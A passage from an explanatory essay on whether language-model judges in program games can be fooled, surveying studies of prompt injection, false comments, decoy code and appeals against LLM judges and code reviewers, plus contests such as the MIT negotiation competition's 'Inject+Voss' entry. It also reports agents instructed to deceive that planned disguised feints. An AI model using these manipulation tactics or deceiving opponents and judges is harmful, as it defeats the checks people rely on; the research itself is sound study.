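When each was in the author's text, the plain command did better than the contest winner's trick and only 11 points worse than the genetic search. The study's best-known figure, 73.8%, is the genetic search's success rate against Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model tested. The same strategy succeeded 45.7% of the time on GPT-4 and 42.9% on Claude 3 Opus.

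Attacks succeeded least often on code review, the task closest to a program game. Their success rates there ranged from 32.7% to 51.8%, compared with 50.3% to 68.7% for judging which answer people would prefer. Maloyan and Namiot suggest this is because preference is more subjective. If so, a judge deciding what a program does should be harder to mislead than one deciding whether an essay is good, and a judge reading a vague written policy would fall somewhere in between.

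All of these models were old by late 2026. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) repeats the main figures for the same models, so it does not replicate them on newer ones.

### What carries over to program games

Player 2 controls nothing but its own submission, so the right-hand column of the table overstates the danger, as do attacks on a judge's training. Player 2 also has some advantages over the attackers in these studies. JudgeDeceiver has to beat unknown rivals from an unknown position, and its success rate in one test dropped from 98% to 79% when the judge saw five answers and the search had prepared for four. A judge in a program game reads one submission at a time. Player 2 can take a defecting text *x* and search for an addition δ that minimises

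L(δ) = −log P(accept | *c*, *x* + δ).

Because there is no rival, the judge also gives an absolute assessment, the kind that Raina and colleagues found much easier to manipulate than a comparison.

In a one-shot game, player 2 needs to fool the judge only once. Experiments usually report an average over many texts, but player 2 can test many candidates on a copy of the judge and submit the best. If each of 50 texts had a 5% chance of working and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 92%. Real outcomes are not independent, because a judge that resists one command will probably resist similar ones. Without a good copy of the judge, player 2 cannot tell which candidate is best and has only one attempt, so the average is a better guide to the chance of success.

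A yes-or-no verdict can be harder to change than a score, because a small shift that would raise a score achieves nothing unless it takes the judge past the point where it accepts. A verdict does give the search a single word to aim for, and player 2 needs only acceptance. In Maloyan and Namiot's experiments, though, attacks changed verdicts much less often than they succeeded by the broader measure. For the genetic search, the figures were 35.6% against 73.8% on Gemma 3 4B and 24.1% against 42.9% on Claude 3 Opus. A submission that the judge already finds borderline is therefore easier to get accepted than one that openly defects.

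Current models resist most known injections, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks which adapt to the target still succeed. *INFUSE* (2026) found that newer or more capable agents are not consistently safer.

When player 2 submits a written policy, its own model also reads any instruction embedded in the text, which doesn't happen with a code comment. A command to "accept" that works on player 1's judge might also lead player 2's agent to accept player 1 and cooperate, which would make the judge's verdict correct. To defect successfully, player 2 needs wording that sways the judge without changing its own agent's behaviour, which is harder if both players use the same model.

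## Misleading code and appeals to the judge

A defector could use misdescription or appeals to fool even a judge that ignores every command in a submission. *Misdescription* means using false comments, names or explanations to mislead the judge about what the submission does. An *appeal* is an attempt to win the judge's favour through authority, sympathy, moral argument or flattery.

Suppose player 2 wants a program that always defects to look like one that reciprocates. Player 2 can put a false comment above the line that chooses the move, or give the defecting function a reassuring name. Player 2 can also add a decoy, such as a complete cooperative strategy that the program never uses, and move the real decision into a helper function with a dull name. None of this affects the program's moves, so it could not mislead a reader who followed only the code that runs, but a language model also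 reads the comments, names and unused code.

### False comments, names and decoys

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models could predict the output of short Python programs, a task much like predicting a program's move. The researchers altered the programs without changing their output and measured how much accuracy fell when the models had to answer immediately. False comments about what the code does lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points when the researchers instead replaced the names, rewrote the conditions in a roundabout form and added irrelevant code, all in the same program. False statements in print commands lowered accuracy nearly as much as false comments, and a tool that deletes comments would leave those statements in place.

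A third kind of false text was a plausible but wrong hint about the result. It lowered scores by 11.1 points on average, but two Claude 3.5 models lost more than 30 points on a set of programs people had written for the coding site LeetCode. In a program game, the equivalent would be a comment with a false explanation of why the program ends up cooperating.

Models also rely on names when the names are informative. Replacing them with generic ones lowered scores by 8.2 points on the LeetCode programs, whose function names describe their purpose. Scores fell only 2.4 points on the other programs, where every function was already named `f`.

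Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, studied judges that decide whether code is correct. They took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and made superficial changes to the solutions. The table shows how often four of their six judges rejected incorrect Python code.

| Judge | Unaltered | Comment declaring the code correct | Comment claiming an expert author | Random variable names | One unused function |
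|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 51.0% | 60.8% | 55.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 51.8% | 60.2% | 51.8% | 56.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 58.1% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 82.8% |

A comment that declared the code correct helped incorrect code the most, while a claim of expert authorship did little. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding several did. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected only 44.9% of incorrect programs that contained six unused functions. These functions came from unrelated problems, so a decoy that looks like a cooperative strategy might be more persuasive.

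False comments that described a different task from the one assigned made the judges stricter. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python solutions, for example, fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. The judge seems to have believed the comments and concluded that the programs did the wrong task. A defector would write a comment describing the behaviour that player 1 wants to see, so the same trust in comments would help the defector.

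### What SPARC measures

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, described earlier, was closer to a program game: models predicted cooperation from the code of 239 strategies. The best model on this benchmark, called SPARC, was o4-mini, which scored 87.6% on the original code and only 3.4 points lower when every name was replaced with a meaningless one. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, scored between 82.6% and 84.2% whether the names were original, partly masked or all replaced.

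Models that answered immediately did worse and sometimes depended heavily on the names in the code. Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model built for programming, scored 68.5% on the original code but 49.8% with every name replaced. When it worked through the code step by step, it scored 83.0% on the original and 75.9% with the names replaced.

SPARC removes comments and names but never adds false ones, so these results do not show how well models resist misdescription. A model has to follow the code when the names are uninformative, but it can easily reach the wrong answer by relying on a false name. Adding false comments and names to the same 239 strategies would test resistance directly.

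### Agents with instructions to deceive

The same study let agents write deceptive programs. The agents ran on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and each pair met for ten *meta-rounds*. In every meta-round, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the history of play, planned a strategy in English, and turned the plan into a Python program that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

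They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player earns one point for collecting any coin but loses two points when the opponent collects a coin of that player's colour. Players cooperate by collecting only their own colour.

There were three types of agent. *Payoff maximisers* tried to score as much as possible. *Cooperative* agents also aimed for a high score but had instructions to cooperate where they could and not to deceive. *Deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent through their "code's logic or presentation". Their prompt included a reminder that the opponent would see the code in later rounds, and an instruction to implement the deception without revealing it there.

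GPT-4o then classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly produced *feints*, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. The number of feints may overstate how much deception reached the opponent, because GPT-4o read the agent's English plan as well as its code, while the opponent saw only the code.

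The deceptive agents did not outscore their opponents by much in either game. All three types of agent generally did best against cooperative agents, which lost points to the other two types, but not many.

To find out which type would spread through a population, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used *replicator dynamics*, a model in which types that earn more than average become more common. If *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i* and *A*ᵢⱼ is its average payoff against type *j*, its share changes at the rate

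d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ [(*Ax*)ᵢ − *x*ᵀ*Ax*].

Here (*Ax*)ᵢ is the type's expected payoff against the current population, and *x*ᵀ*Ax* is the population's average payoff. In the Coin Game, every mixture of types ended with only payoff maximisers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which emerged. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents did better there because Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is both cooperative and easy to program.

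### A planned deception and the code that followed

One Coin Game match gives a detailed example of a feint. By the ninth meta-round, a deceptive agent had worked out that its opponent followed a fixed greedy rule for choosing which coin to chase. It planned to list its own possible moves, predict the opponent's reply to each and pick the move with the best result. It also planned to disguise this look-ahead as a greedy rule like the opponent's, but much of the disguise never made it into the program.

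| Disguise in the plan | What the delivered program contains |
|---|---|
| A decoy function that looks like a simple greedy rule | No such function |
| Comments calling the method a slightly improved greedy rule | No comments |
| A look-ahead hidden behind helper functions with generic names | One generic helper, which scores positions; the look-ahead itself is in plain view |
| Helper functions copied from the opponent, to look familiar | Distance and movement functions with the planned names |

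The comments are missing because the prompt for the programming step forbade them, which ruled out the most obvious kind of misdescription. The missing decoy is harder to explain, since the same prompt asked for a program that implemented the plan.

The look-ahead also appears to contain a mistake. It passes the two coins to the opponent-prediction function in the wrong order, so it will often predict that the opponent will chase the wrong coin. The agent had promised a perfect look-ahead in its private plan, so the plan described the program inaccurately, although nobody intended that part to deceive.

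The experiment gives little evidence about whether such disguises work on a judge. During play, the programs examined each other with ordinary parsing tools, not a language model. This parsing was most common in the first meta-round and then declined sharply as agents began to rely on the opponent's past moves. Kimi-K2 read the opponent's code between meta-rounds, so a feint could have misled it then, but it could also compare the code with a record of the opponent's moves. A judge in a one-shot game has no such record.

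Misleading code can also fool parsing tools. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that cooperate with opponents whose code looks similar, and these programs cooperated with each other in 85.5% of their moves. One technique the prompt suggested was counting words for cooperation and defection in the opponent's code. A defector could pass that test by adding cooperative words that have no effect on its moves, but the experiment included no such defector.

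### Appeals from the author

Appeals try to influence the verdict with material that has little or nothing to do with what the submission does. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added seven kinds of appeal to mathematical solutions that contained deliberate errors. They had 14 models grade the solutions from 0 to 5, and analysed four of these judges in detail on six problem sets, which gave 24 combinations of judge and problem set.

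The strongest appeal was a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. It raised the average score in 22 combinations, by a mean of 3.55% in those cases. Asking the judge to count the author's effort raised the score in 23 combinations, but by a mean of only 2.34%. A claim that an expert had checked the solution raised it in 18, by 2.49%, and flattery raised it in 16, by 1.21%. Pity raised the score in only seven and often lowered it. GPT-4o was the most resistant judge, and making a model larger did not make it much more resistant.

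These effects are small. If a wrong solution starts at 3.6, a 3.55% increase adds about 0.13 points, which would rarely turn a rejection into an acceptance. The judges' more serious error was giving many wrong solutions about 3.5 out of 5 in the first place.

Hwang and colleagues tested an appeal telling the judge that a model which values logic and accuracy would naturally agree with the solution. It raised scores by 2.33% in 20 combinations. This was the closest they came to a moral argument, and they did not test an extended one, such as a case for why a decent agent should trust the author. A moral argument may influence the judge more in a program game, where the judge has to decide whether to cooperate and the argument can seem relevant to that decision.

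Judges that choose between two pieces of code also respond to presentation. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested twelve cues, including claims of authority, emotional tone, length and irrelevant distractions. Several cues consistently moved judges towards the candidate they favoured, so accuracy rose when that candidate was the better one and fell substantially when it was not. With a GPT-based judge, a distraction reduced accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. The study put the cues in the judge's own prompt, which player 2 cannot edit, so the same words may have less effect inside a submission.

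Player 1 may not be able to detect such influence by reading the judge's reasons. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labelling an answer as new made both judges tested more likely to choose it. Their explanations usually praised the answer's content and rarely mentioned the label.

### A plausible explanation works as well as rhetoric

An author may not need rhetoric to mislead a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct, varying only the explanation that accompanied each answer. These judges had to check text against an image, whereas a judge in a program game checks text against code.

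The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, 29.7% when they saw an ordinary one, and 29.9% when they saw one written to be persuasive. The persuasive explanations used 41 techniques, including threats, but the more rhetorical techniques were no more effective than the others. Generic text that didn't support the specific answer made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. To mislead the judges, an explanation had to support the particular answer, in the way a good misdescription supports a particular program.

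Explanations also made the judges less likely to reject correct answers, with the rate falling from 23.3% to 12.6%. Cai and colleagues used *signal detection theory* to separate a change in strictness from a change in ability. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and *r* the share of right answers that it rejects. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

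*d′* = *z*(*w*) − *z*(*r*)  and  *c* = ½[*z*(*w*) + *z*(*r*)].

A higher *d′* means the judge is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower *c* means it is more willing to accept. With the average rates above, *d′* barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61, while *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The judge-by-judge analysis also found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in ability. In a program game, a judge that shifts this way rejects fewer honest players but also accepts more defectors.

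The newer commercial models were less affected on average. GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35.4% to 27.1% with an ordinary explanation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%. Luna became more accepting on a separate set of images, so its resistance may not be general.

### Conflicting results from security review

Security reviewers face a problem much like player 1's, because an attacker may have written the code under review and want the reviewer to miss a harmful flaw in it. Researchers who tested language models as reviewers in 2026 reached quite different conclusions about how easily text can mislead the models.

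In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known flaw, and gave them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some versions had false comments claiming that a security team had approved the code or that another system made it safe. These comments changed the models' detection rates by −5% to +4%, and no change was statistically significant. More elaborate deceptions, such as detailed records of a fictional review, did no better on the 30 programs that included them.

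Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found large effects when they changed the information around the code. They told eight models that the author was either a senior security engineer or a new junior developer, stressed either the benefits of approving safe code or the harm of missing a flaw, and reported that an earlier automated check had found the code either safe or vulnerable. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable C and C++ programs the models caught with the alarming version minus the percentage they caught with the reassuring one. A negative number means they caught more with the reassuring version.

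| Model | Author's reputation | Stated consequences | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | 21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| Average of five open models | 18.4 | 29.2 | 18.8 |

Reputation affected the three commercial models much less than the open ones. GPT 5.2 even checked code more carefully when it supposedly came from an expert. The average effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was small because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The author's description changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable programs, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. The stated consequences affected every model. In a program game, player 1 writes the judge's instructions, so player 2 could only imitate this effect by describing in the submission how bad it would be to reject an honest partner.

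The difficulty of the code probably explains part of the disagreement. Thornton's programs were synthetic, standard analysis tools could find every flaw, and the commercial models caught 89–96% of the flaws when the code had no comments. Shahriar and colleagues used real code, and half of their C and C++ samples were vulnerable. In their reputation tests, only about half of the programs that the models flagged were vulnerable, so the models did little better than guessing. A judge that cannot identify flaws from the code may rely more on the other text it reads. Reputation also had about twice as much effect on flaws that require reasoning about the program's state as on flaws with a recognisable pattern.

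Attackers who revise their text can do much better than Thornton's fixed comments did. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment by Alexopoulos and others in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review systems. Blunt descriptions sometimes backfired by making the reviewer suspicious. Shahriar and colleagues combined forged author information with a fake scan report and suppressed up to 97% of a reviewer's earlier detections. Player 2 could likewise refine misleading text by testing it on a copy of player 1's judge.

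### Can a capable judge simply trace the code?

Comments, decoys and flattery do not change what a program does, so one might expect a capable judge to ignore them and reach the right answer by working through the code line by line. If so, misleading descriptions and appeals to the judge are a weakness of older models that will disappear as models improve.

Several results suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes models harder to mislead. When Lam and colleagues let ordinary models reason this way, the relative loss of accuracy from false comments fell from 24% to 15%, and the loss from wrong hints fell from 20% to 6%. DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons first, lost at most 3.4 points to either. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without such reasoning on difficult chat responses. The judges that reasoned were 5 to 12 points more consistent when the researchers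 introduced irrelevant cues.

A judge that can trace a program correctly may still not trust the result. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, predicted the output of at least 98% of Lam and colleagues' unaltered programs. Plausible wrong hints lowered its accuracy by 13 points on one set and 28 on the other, and both drops were larger than at its low setting. The reasoning model QwQ-32B calculated the right output for one program, noticed that the hint disagreed, and rechecked its work repeatedly until its reasoning broke down into thousands of repetitions of "Hmm". Such collapses were rare, with four cases in 479 programs.

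Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging each Python program. This reduced the average effect of superficial changes on its accuracy on incorrect code from 8.4 points to 4.1, but it also lowered its accuracy on unaltered code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

Reasoning also helps less when there is no definite fact to check. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models by falsely claiming that most people preferred the wrong answer. Reasoning models resisted this better than ordinary models on factual questions, but on questions of human preference even DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped sharply. It often began with its own assessment and then reasoned its way to agreeing with the supposed majority. A written policy does lead to a definite move, but the judge cannot calculate that move from the words alone.

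The same limit applies to code that calls a language model. In the honest match described earlier, player 1's Python program sends the opponent's text to a judge model and acts on the verdict. A reader can trace the program up to that call and confirm that it cooperates on "accept", but must then predict what the judge will return. Player 2 could submit a program with the same structure but a prompt that makes its judge reject almost everyone, and describe that prompt as a fair test of reciprocity.

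The objection is probably right about the best current judges most of the time, if the program is short, has no randomness and doesn't call a model. The exceptions matter because a defector chooses which program to submit and needs to find only one that the judge misreads. The best model on SPARC in 2025 misjudged 12% of strategies with their names masked, although nobody had written them to be misread. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes.

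## Contests in which agents read or addressed each other's prompts

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the misleading text or had a model write it. In a contest, the entrants decide what to write, and they want to win. Programmers, forum users and negotiators have entered several contests in which their agents interacted with other people's agents. These contests differed in how much each agent could read and how much its author could gain by deceiving.

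### The 2013 tournament with visible source code

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong, an online forum. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. Each function played every other function once, received its opponent's source code, and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". A function could search the opponent's text for particular words, or run the opponent's code against an imaginary player to see what it would do. Twenty-one people entered, and the entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

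No language models took part, so an entrant who wanted to deceive had to fool another program. The easiest way might have been to make the opponent crash or run out of time, and Mennen chose the payoffs to prevent this. A function that failed got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. A defector whose opponent timed out therefore got 1 point, the same as if both had defected, and gained nothing by causing the failure.

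The opponent got 0 points instead of 1. A forum user pointed out before the contest that this would give the defector an advantage over a rival. Mennen agreed but expected the effect to be small if there were many entries.

An entrant called Quinn submitted a program that exploited the ten-second time limit. The program cooperated with opponents that always cooperate. Against any other opponent, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that simulated it twice would exceed the limit. Quinn expected such opponents to defect anyway and wanted to take a point from them. At least one program did time out.

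Quinn's cooperation with unconditional cooperators was also a trick. Mennen's sample entry cooperated with any program that would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, and Quinn hoped other entries would use a similar test. Quinn's program would pass the test and then defect against the tester. A judge has the same weakness if it checks how a submission treats a third party instead of how it will treat the judge's own player.

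Some entries examined the wording of the opponent's code. The program that finished last searched for words such as "quine" and "eval", and its rule would have accepted a program that always defects, because such a program contains none of them. Another entrant tried to write a program that recognised copies of itself. After the contest, this entrant advised anyone who might face the same programs again to put a certain word in their code, apparently because this entrant's program would mistake any text containing that word, even a defector's, for a copy.

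The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, and the winner's was biased towards defection. They scored 39, 38 and 36. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, so luck mattered a great deal in a single run. When a forum user ran the tournament another 100 times, Quinn's program had the highest average, 37.1 points, and the official winner's averaged 35.0. The nine-second wait cannot have raised Quinn's score, but it lowered other people's, and only one point separated first place from second in the official run.

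### Rewards for rank

Quinn's wait made sense only because the prize depended on rank. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld explains why such prizes cause trouble. Ideally, an organiser would pay entrants in proportion to their strategies' points. But that would pay people merely for entering, and charging a fee to offset this might bring the contest under gambling law. Organisers therefore usually reward the highest scorers with money or just attention.

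An entrant rewarded for rank can benefit from an opponent's loss. Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players occasionally get a chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, without being detected or changing their own score. Players who care only about their own points have no reason to do this, but players who care about rank always do, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

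Fooling a judge is more attractive for the same reason. A player who defects against a deceived opponent gains only 2 points over mutual cooperation, but goes from level with that opponent to 5 points ahead. If they are the only two entrants, only the difference in their scores counts, so neither player has any reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, since both leave them level. In a larger field, the deceiver gains 5 points on the deceived opponent and 2 on every other entrant.

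Oesterheld thinks spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, because they offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself. It matters more in complicated games, in tournaments with few entrants, and when only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other. Rewards for rank also encourage gambling. If only the top places count, a strategy with a 10% chance of scoring 100 and a 90% chance of scoring nothing can be a better entry than one that reliably scores 90. This may have helped the random programs in 2013.

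Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants randomly into two groups. Each strategy plays every strategy in the other group and none in its own, and the organiser ranks each group separately. No entrant is ranked against anyone they play, so hurting an opponent no longer improves anyone's position, and Quinn would have had no reason to wait nine seconds.

This design gives less information about each strategy, since in a field of 40 a strategy would face 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also undo the design by running all the published strategies against each other and announcing a single winner, or by comparing the top scores of the two groups. If entrants cared about that unofficial ranking, they would again have an incentive to hurt opponents. An organiser could publish the rankings without the scores, but then nobody could tell a narrow second place from a distant one.

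The two-group design removes the incentive for spite but leaves the ordinary incentive to deceive, because fooling a judge earns 2 extra points, which help the deceiver overtake the rest of their own group.

Oesterheld has also run an "open-prompt" Prisoner's Dilemma tournament and paid a cash reward to the top-ranked strategy.

### The Open Strategy Dictator Game

Michael Glass launched the Open Strategy Dictator Game in November 2025. Entrants describe their strategies in plain language, usually in a few paragraphs. In each round, one player is the dictator, who decides how to divide an endowment, and the other is the recipient, who has no say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both players' texts and works out what division the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays against every other, so a player's text serves as instructions when that player is the dictator and as evidence for the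 dictator's decision when that player is the recipient.

In one version, the dictator could divide 60 units in any way. A later version allowed only two choices, sharing equally or taking everything. Glass made utility logarithmic, so each extra unit is worth less the more a player already has. An increase from 15 units to 30 is worth as much as one from 30 to 60, which makes an equal split better for the two players together.

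A recipient who misleads the model into changing one verdict can get half the endowment instead of nothing. A dishonest player would ideally submit a text that tells the model to keep everything when the player is the dictator, but looks generous when the player is the recipient. This works only if the model reads the text differently in the two roles.

To help keep the roles apart, the prompt instructs the model to follow only the dictator's strategy and explains that the recipient's text is included because the dictator's decision may depend on it. The dictator's text appears as ordinary prose, while the recipient's appears as a list of numbered lines in a data format. The difference in format helps the model distinguish instructions from evidence, but a hostile author could exploit it by writing a text that describes one policy for when it appears as prose and another for when it appears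 as numbered lines.

One forum commenter expected the contest to turn into "adversarial prompt-writing (accidentally or otherwise)". The commenter thought the best entry would be whatever text made a model treat the text's author well, regardless of the other strategy's content, and suggested using programs instead. Someone replied that a person reviews the strategies and rejects clear attempts at prompt injection, and that programs had proved unworkable because any program able to analyse others is too complex for them to analyse.

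Manual review is a reasonable defence against embedded instructions that a person can recognise. It is less effective against misdescription and appeals, which can look like ordinary policy text. It also does little to catch an honest-looking phrase that an entrant kept only because it raised their score.

### What the model did in six rounds

The published rounds include the prompt and the model's full response, so anyone can check whether the model interpreted the opponent correctly. In *Round 4*, the dictator was "anti-exploiter", which splits equally with players who aim to cooperate. The recipient was "tiger", whose whole policy is a roar and a statement that it always keeps all 60 units. The model classified tiger as selfish and gave it nothing.

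That verdict was easy because tiger was openly selfish. Anti-exploiter's rule checks whether a strategy intends to share with more than copies of itself, and whether it "could be described as kind, cooperative or generous". The second check depends partly on how a text sounds, so a selfish player with a warmer style might have come much closer to passing.

Tiger's policy also looks a little like an embedded instruction, because it specifies an output in the exact format the model must use. In *Round 14*, tiger faced "friend-to-all", a dictator that always splits equally. The model treated tiger's line as a description of tiger's own behaviour and gave each player 30 units. This is only weak evidence that the model resists injection, because copying tiger's line would have given all 60 units to the dictator, while a real attack would have tried to get them all for tiger.

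A strategy called "chivalry" better tests whether the model separates instructions from evidence. It treats opponents as they would treat someone who always shares, and its text is written as a command to the reader to adopt the other player's strategy and apply it to such a person. In *Round 20*, chivalry was the recipient and the dictator was "hard-line", which takes everything from both selfish players and players who share unconditionally.

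The model did not carry out chivalry's command. It used the command to predict what chivalry would do:

1. Chivalry asks how hard-line would treat a player who always shares.
2. Hard-line would take everything from that player, because it considers unconditional sharing too generous.
3. Chivalry would therefore take everything from hard-line.
4. Hard-line counts anyone who will not share with it as selfish, so it takes everything from chivalry.

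The players swapped roles in *Round 32*, and chivalry took everything from hard-line, as the model had predicted from a text that consisted almost entirely of commands. Nobody had written those commands to hijack the model, though, and obeying them in Round 20 would have produced the same decision.

A judge can also apply a rule correctly when the rule is a poor guide to cooperation. The dictator in *Round 26*, "intelligence", shares only with strategies that depend on the other player's strategy in a way that would be hard to write as a simple Python script. When it faced friend-to-all, which always shares, the model wrote a two-line Python function that does the same thing, decided that friend-to-all was not intelligent, and took everything. The rule rewards complexity, so a selfish player could try to satisfy it with an elaborate policy that rarely shares.

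The model had much more trouble in *Round 29*, where hard-line met "universalizability". This recipient imagines a tournament full of copies of its opponent and shares if those copies would share with each other. Hard-line's definition of "overly generous" covers strategies that share with selfish players or that share without some condition on the other player's willingness to share with conditional cooperators. The model reversed its position several times on whether universalizability met this definition, then decided that it did not and split the endowment equally.

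That decision is open to dispute. Hard-line's text also states a principle, to share only if doing so is necessary and sufficient for the other player to share in return. Universalizability's choice depends on how copies of hard-line would treat each other, not on whether hard-line shares in this match, so hard-line could apparently have taken everything and still received half when the roles were reversed. The model's analysis did not discuss the principle. Nothing in universalizability's text looks like a trick, yet it gained 30 units from a reading that another judge might have rejected. A human reviewer would find it hard to catch an author who deliberately wrote for such borderline cases.

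The six rounds involved a few strategies, none of which appears to attack the model. The rounds show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could interpret plain-language policies well in late 2025, including policies that refer to each other. They do not measure how often deception succeeds.

### The MIT negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes a much larger contest held online in February 2025. The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries and were recruited through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. They wrote 451 prompts for negotiating agents across the rounds, and the agents conducted 180,098 negotiations.

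Participants first practised in a test environment, where their agents bargained over a used lamp. A preliminary round then used a table, to test whether the prompts worked on an object their authors had not prepared for. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in several scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The chair sale involves only a price, but the contracts cover several issues, so both sides can gain by trading concessions.

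The organisers assessed each agent on how much value it claimed for itself, how much value the two sides created together, what impression it left on the other agent, and how quickly it finished. Top performers received public recognition, a training course and admission to a summit on AI and negotiation.

The agents could read each other's messages but not each other's prompts. An entrant could therefore address an opponent's model directly, as in a program game, while keeping the plan behind the messages secret.

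One entry, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection to extract private information. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the entry sent a message that resembled a system instruction and asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The message falsely promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer.

Suppose a seller plans to ask $200 for a chair but would accept as little as $120. A buyer who learns both figures can offer $120 and refuse to go higher. Inject+Voss performed very well overall, especially at claiming value. Walsh suggests in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the tactic would not work as well on people, who would probably recognise the request as inappropriate.

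This is the contests' clearest case of an entrant's injection succeeding against other people's agents. The tactic would help little in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no hidden price to discover.

Agents could also do well without injection. The overall winner, "NegoMate", had instructions to prepare for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by analysing its goals, ranking the issues and deciding when to walk away. *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, by an entrant from the negotiation software company Pactum, contrasts skilful communication with exploiting technical oversights and calls for strong safeguards in negotiating agents.

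### Warmth and hidden prompts

Vaccaro and colleagues also had GPT-4.5 rate each of the competition's prompts from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and estimated how the ratings related to results. Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts earned more points, created more value and left a better impression. They also asked more questions and expressed more gratitude.

Warm agents did better mainly because they reached more deals, so their success conflicts less than it seems to with the small effects of flattery and pity on models that grade mathematics. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and more dominant agents earned more. Warmth may have made opponents more willing to agree, or made the warm agents themselves more willing to concede. The regressions cannot separate these explanations, because each prompt affected both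 what an agent wrote and what it accepted.

Two entries show how much depended on keeping the prompts hidden. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its opponents often walked away, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned by listening to get as much value as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

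An opponent that read Therapist 2.0's prompt would have seen why Therapist 2.0 was so attentive. An opponent that read Inject+Voss's prompt would have known about the false promise before receiving it. Publishing prompts would therefore have made some of these tactics harder. It would also have given agents another way to manipulate an opponent's model, because that model would have had to read the entire prompt.

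### Injected text in a simulated market

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which customers' agents exchange messages with businesses' agents and choose whom to pay. A business that wins a customer with a misleading message gains directly from the model's mistake, much like a defector who gets a judge to accept, though the business, unlike the defector, has to beat rivals.

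Microsoft's researchers tested how models responded when businesses sent them manipulative text, including injected instructions. Smaller models often followed the injected instructions, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was almost immune. A later test with a network of agents found that frontier models were vulnerable. An agent in a network receives text from many others and may pass it on, so resistance in a single exchange does not guarantee resistance across the network.

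### Conditions that no contest combined

A direct test of whether entrants can manipulate language-model judges would have the models read complete submissions, offer a prize worth working for, and let entrants write whatever they liked. Each contest lacked at least one of these conditions.

| Contest | What an agent could read | Reader | Reward | Limits on manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 tournament | The opponent's full code | Another program | Half a bitcoin for first place | Ban on file access; no points for making an opponent fail |
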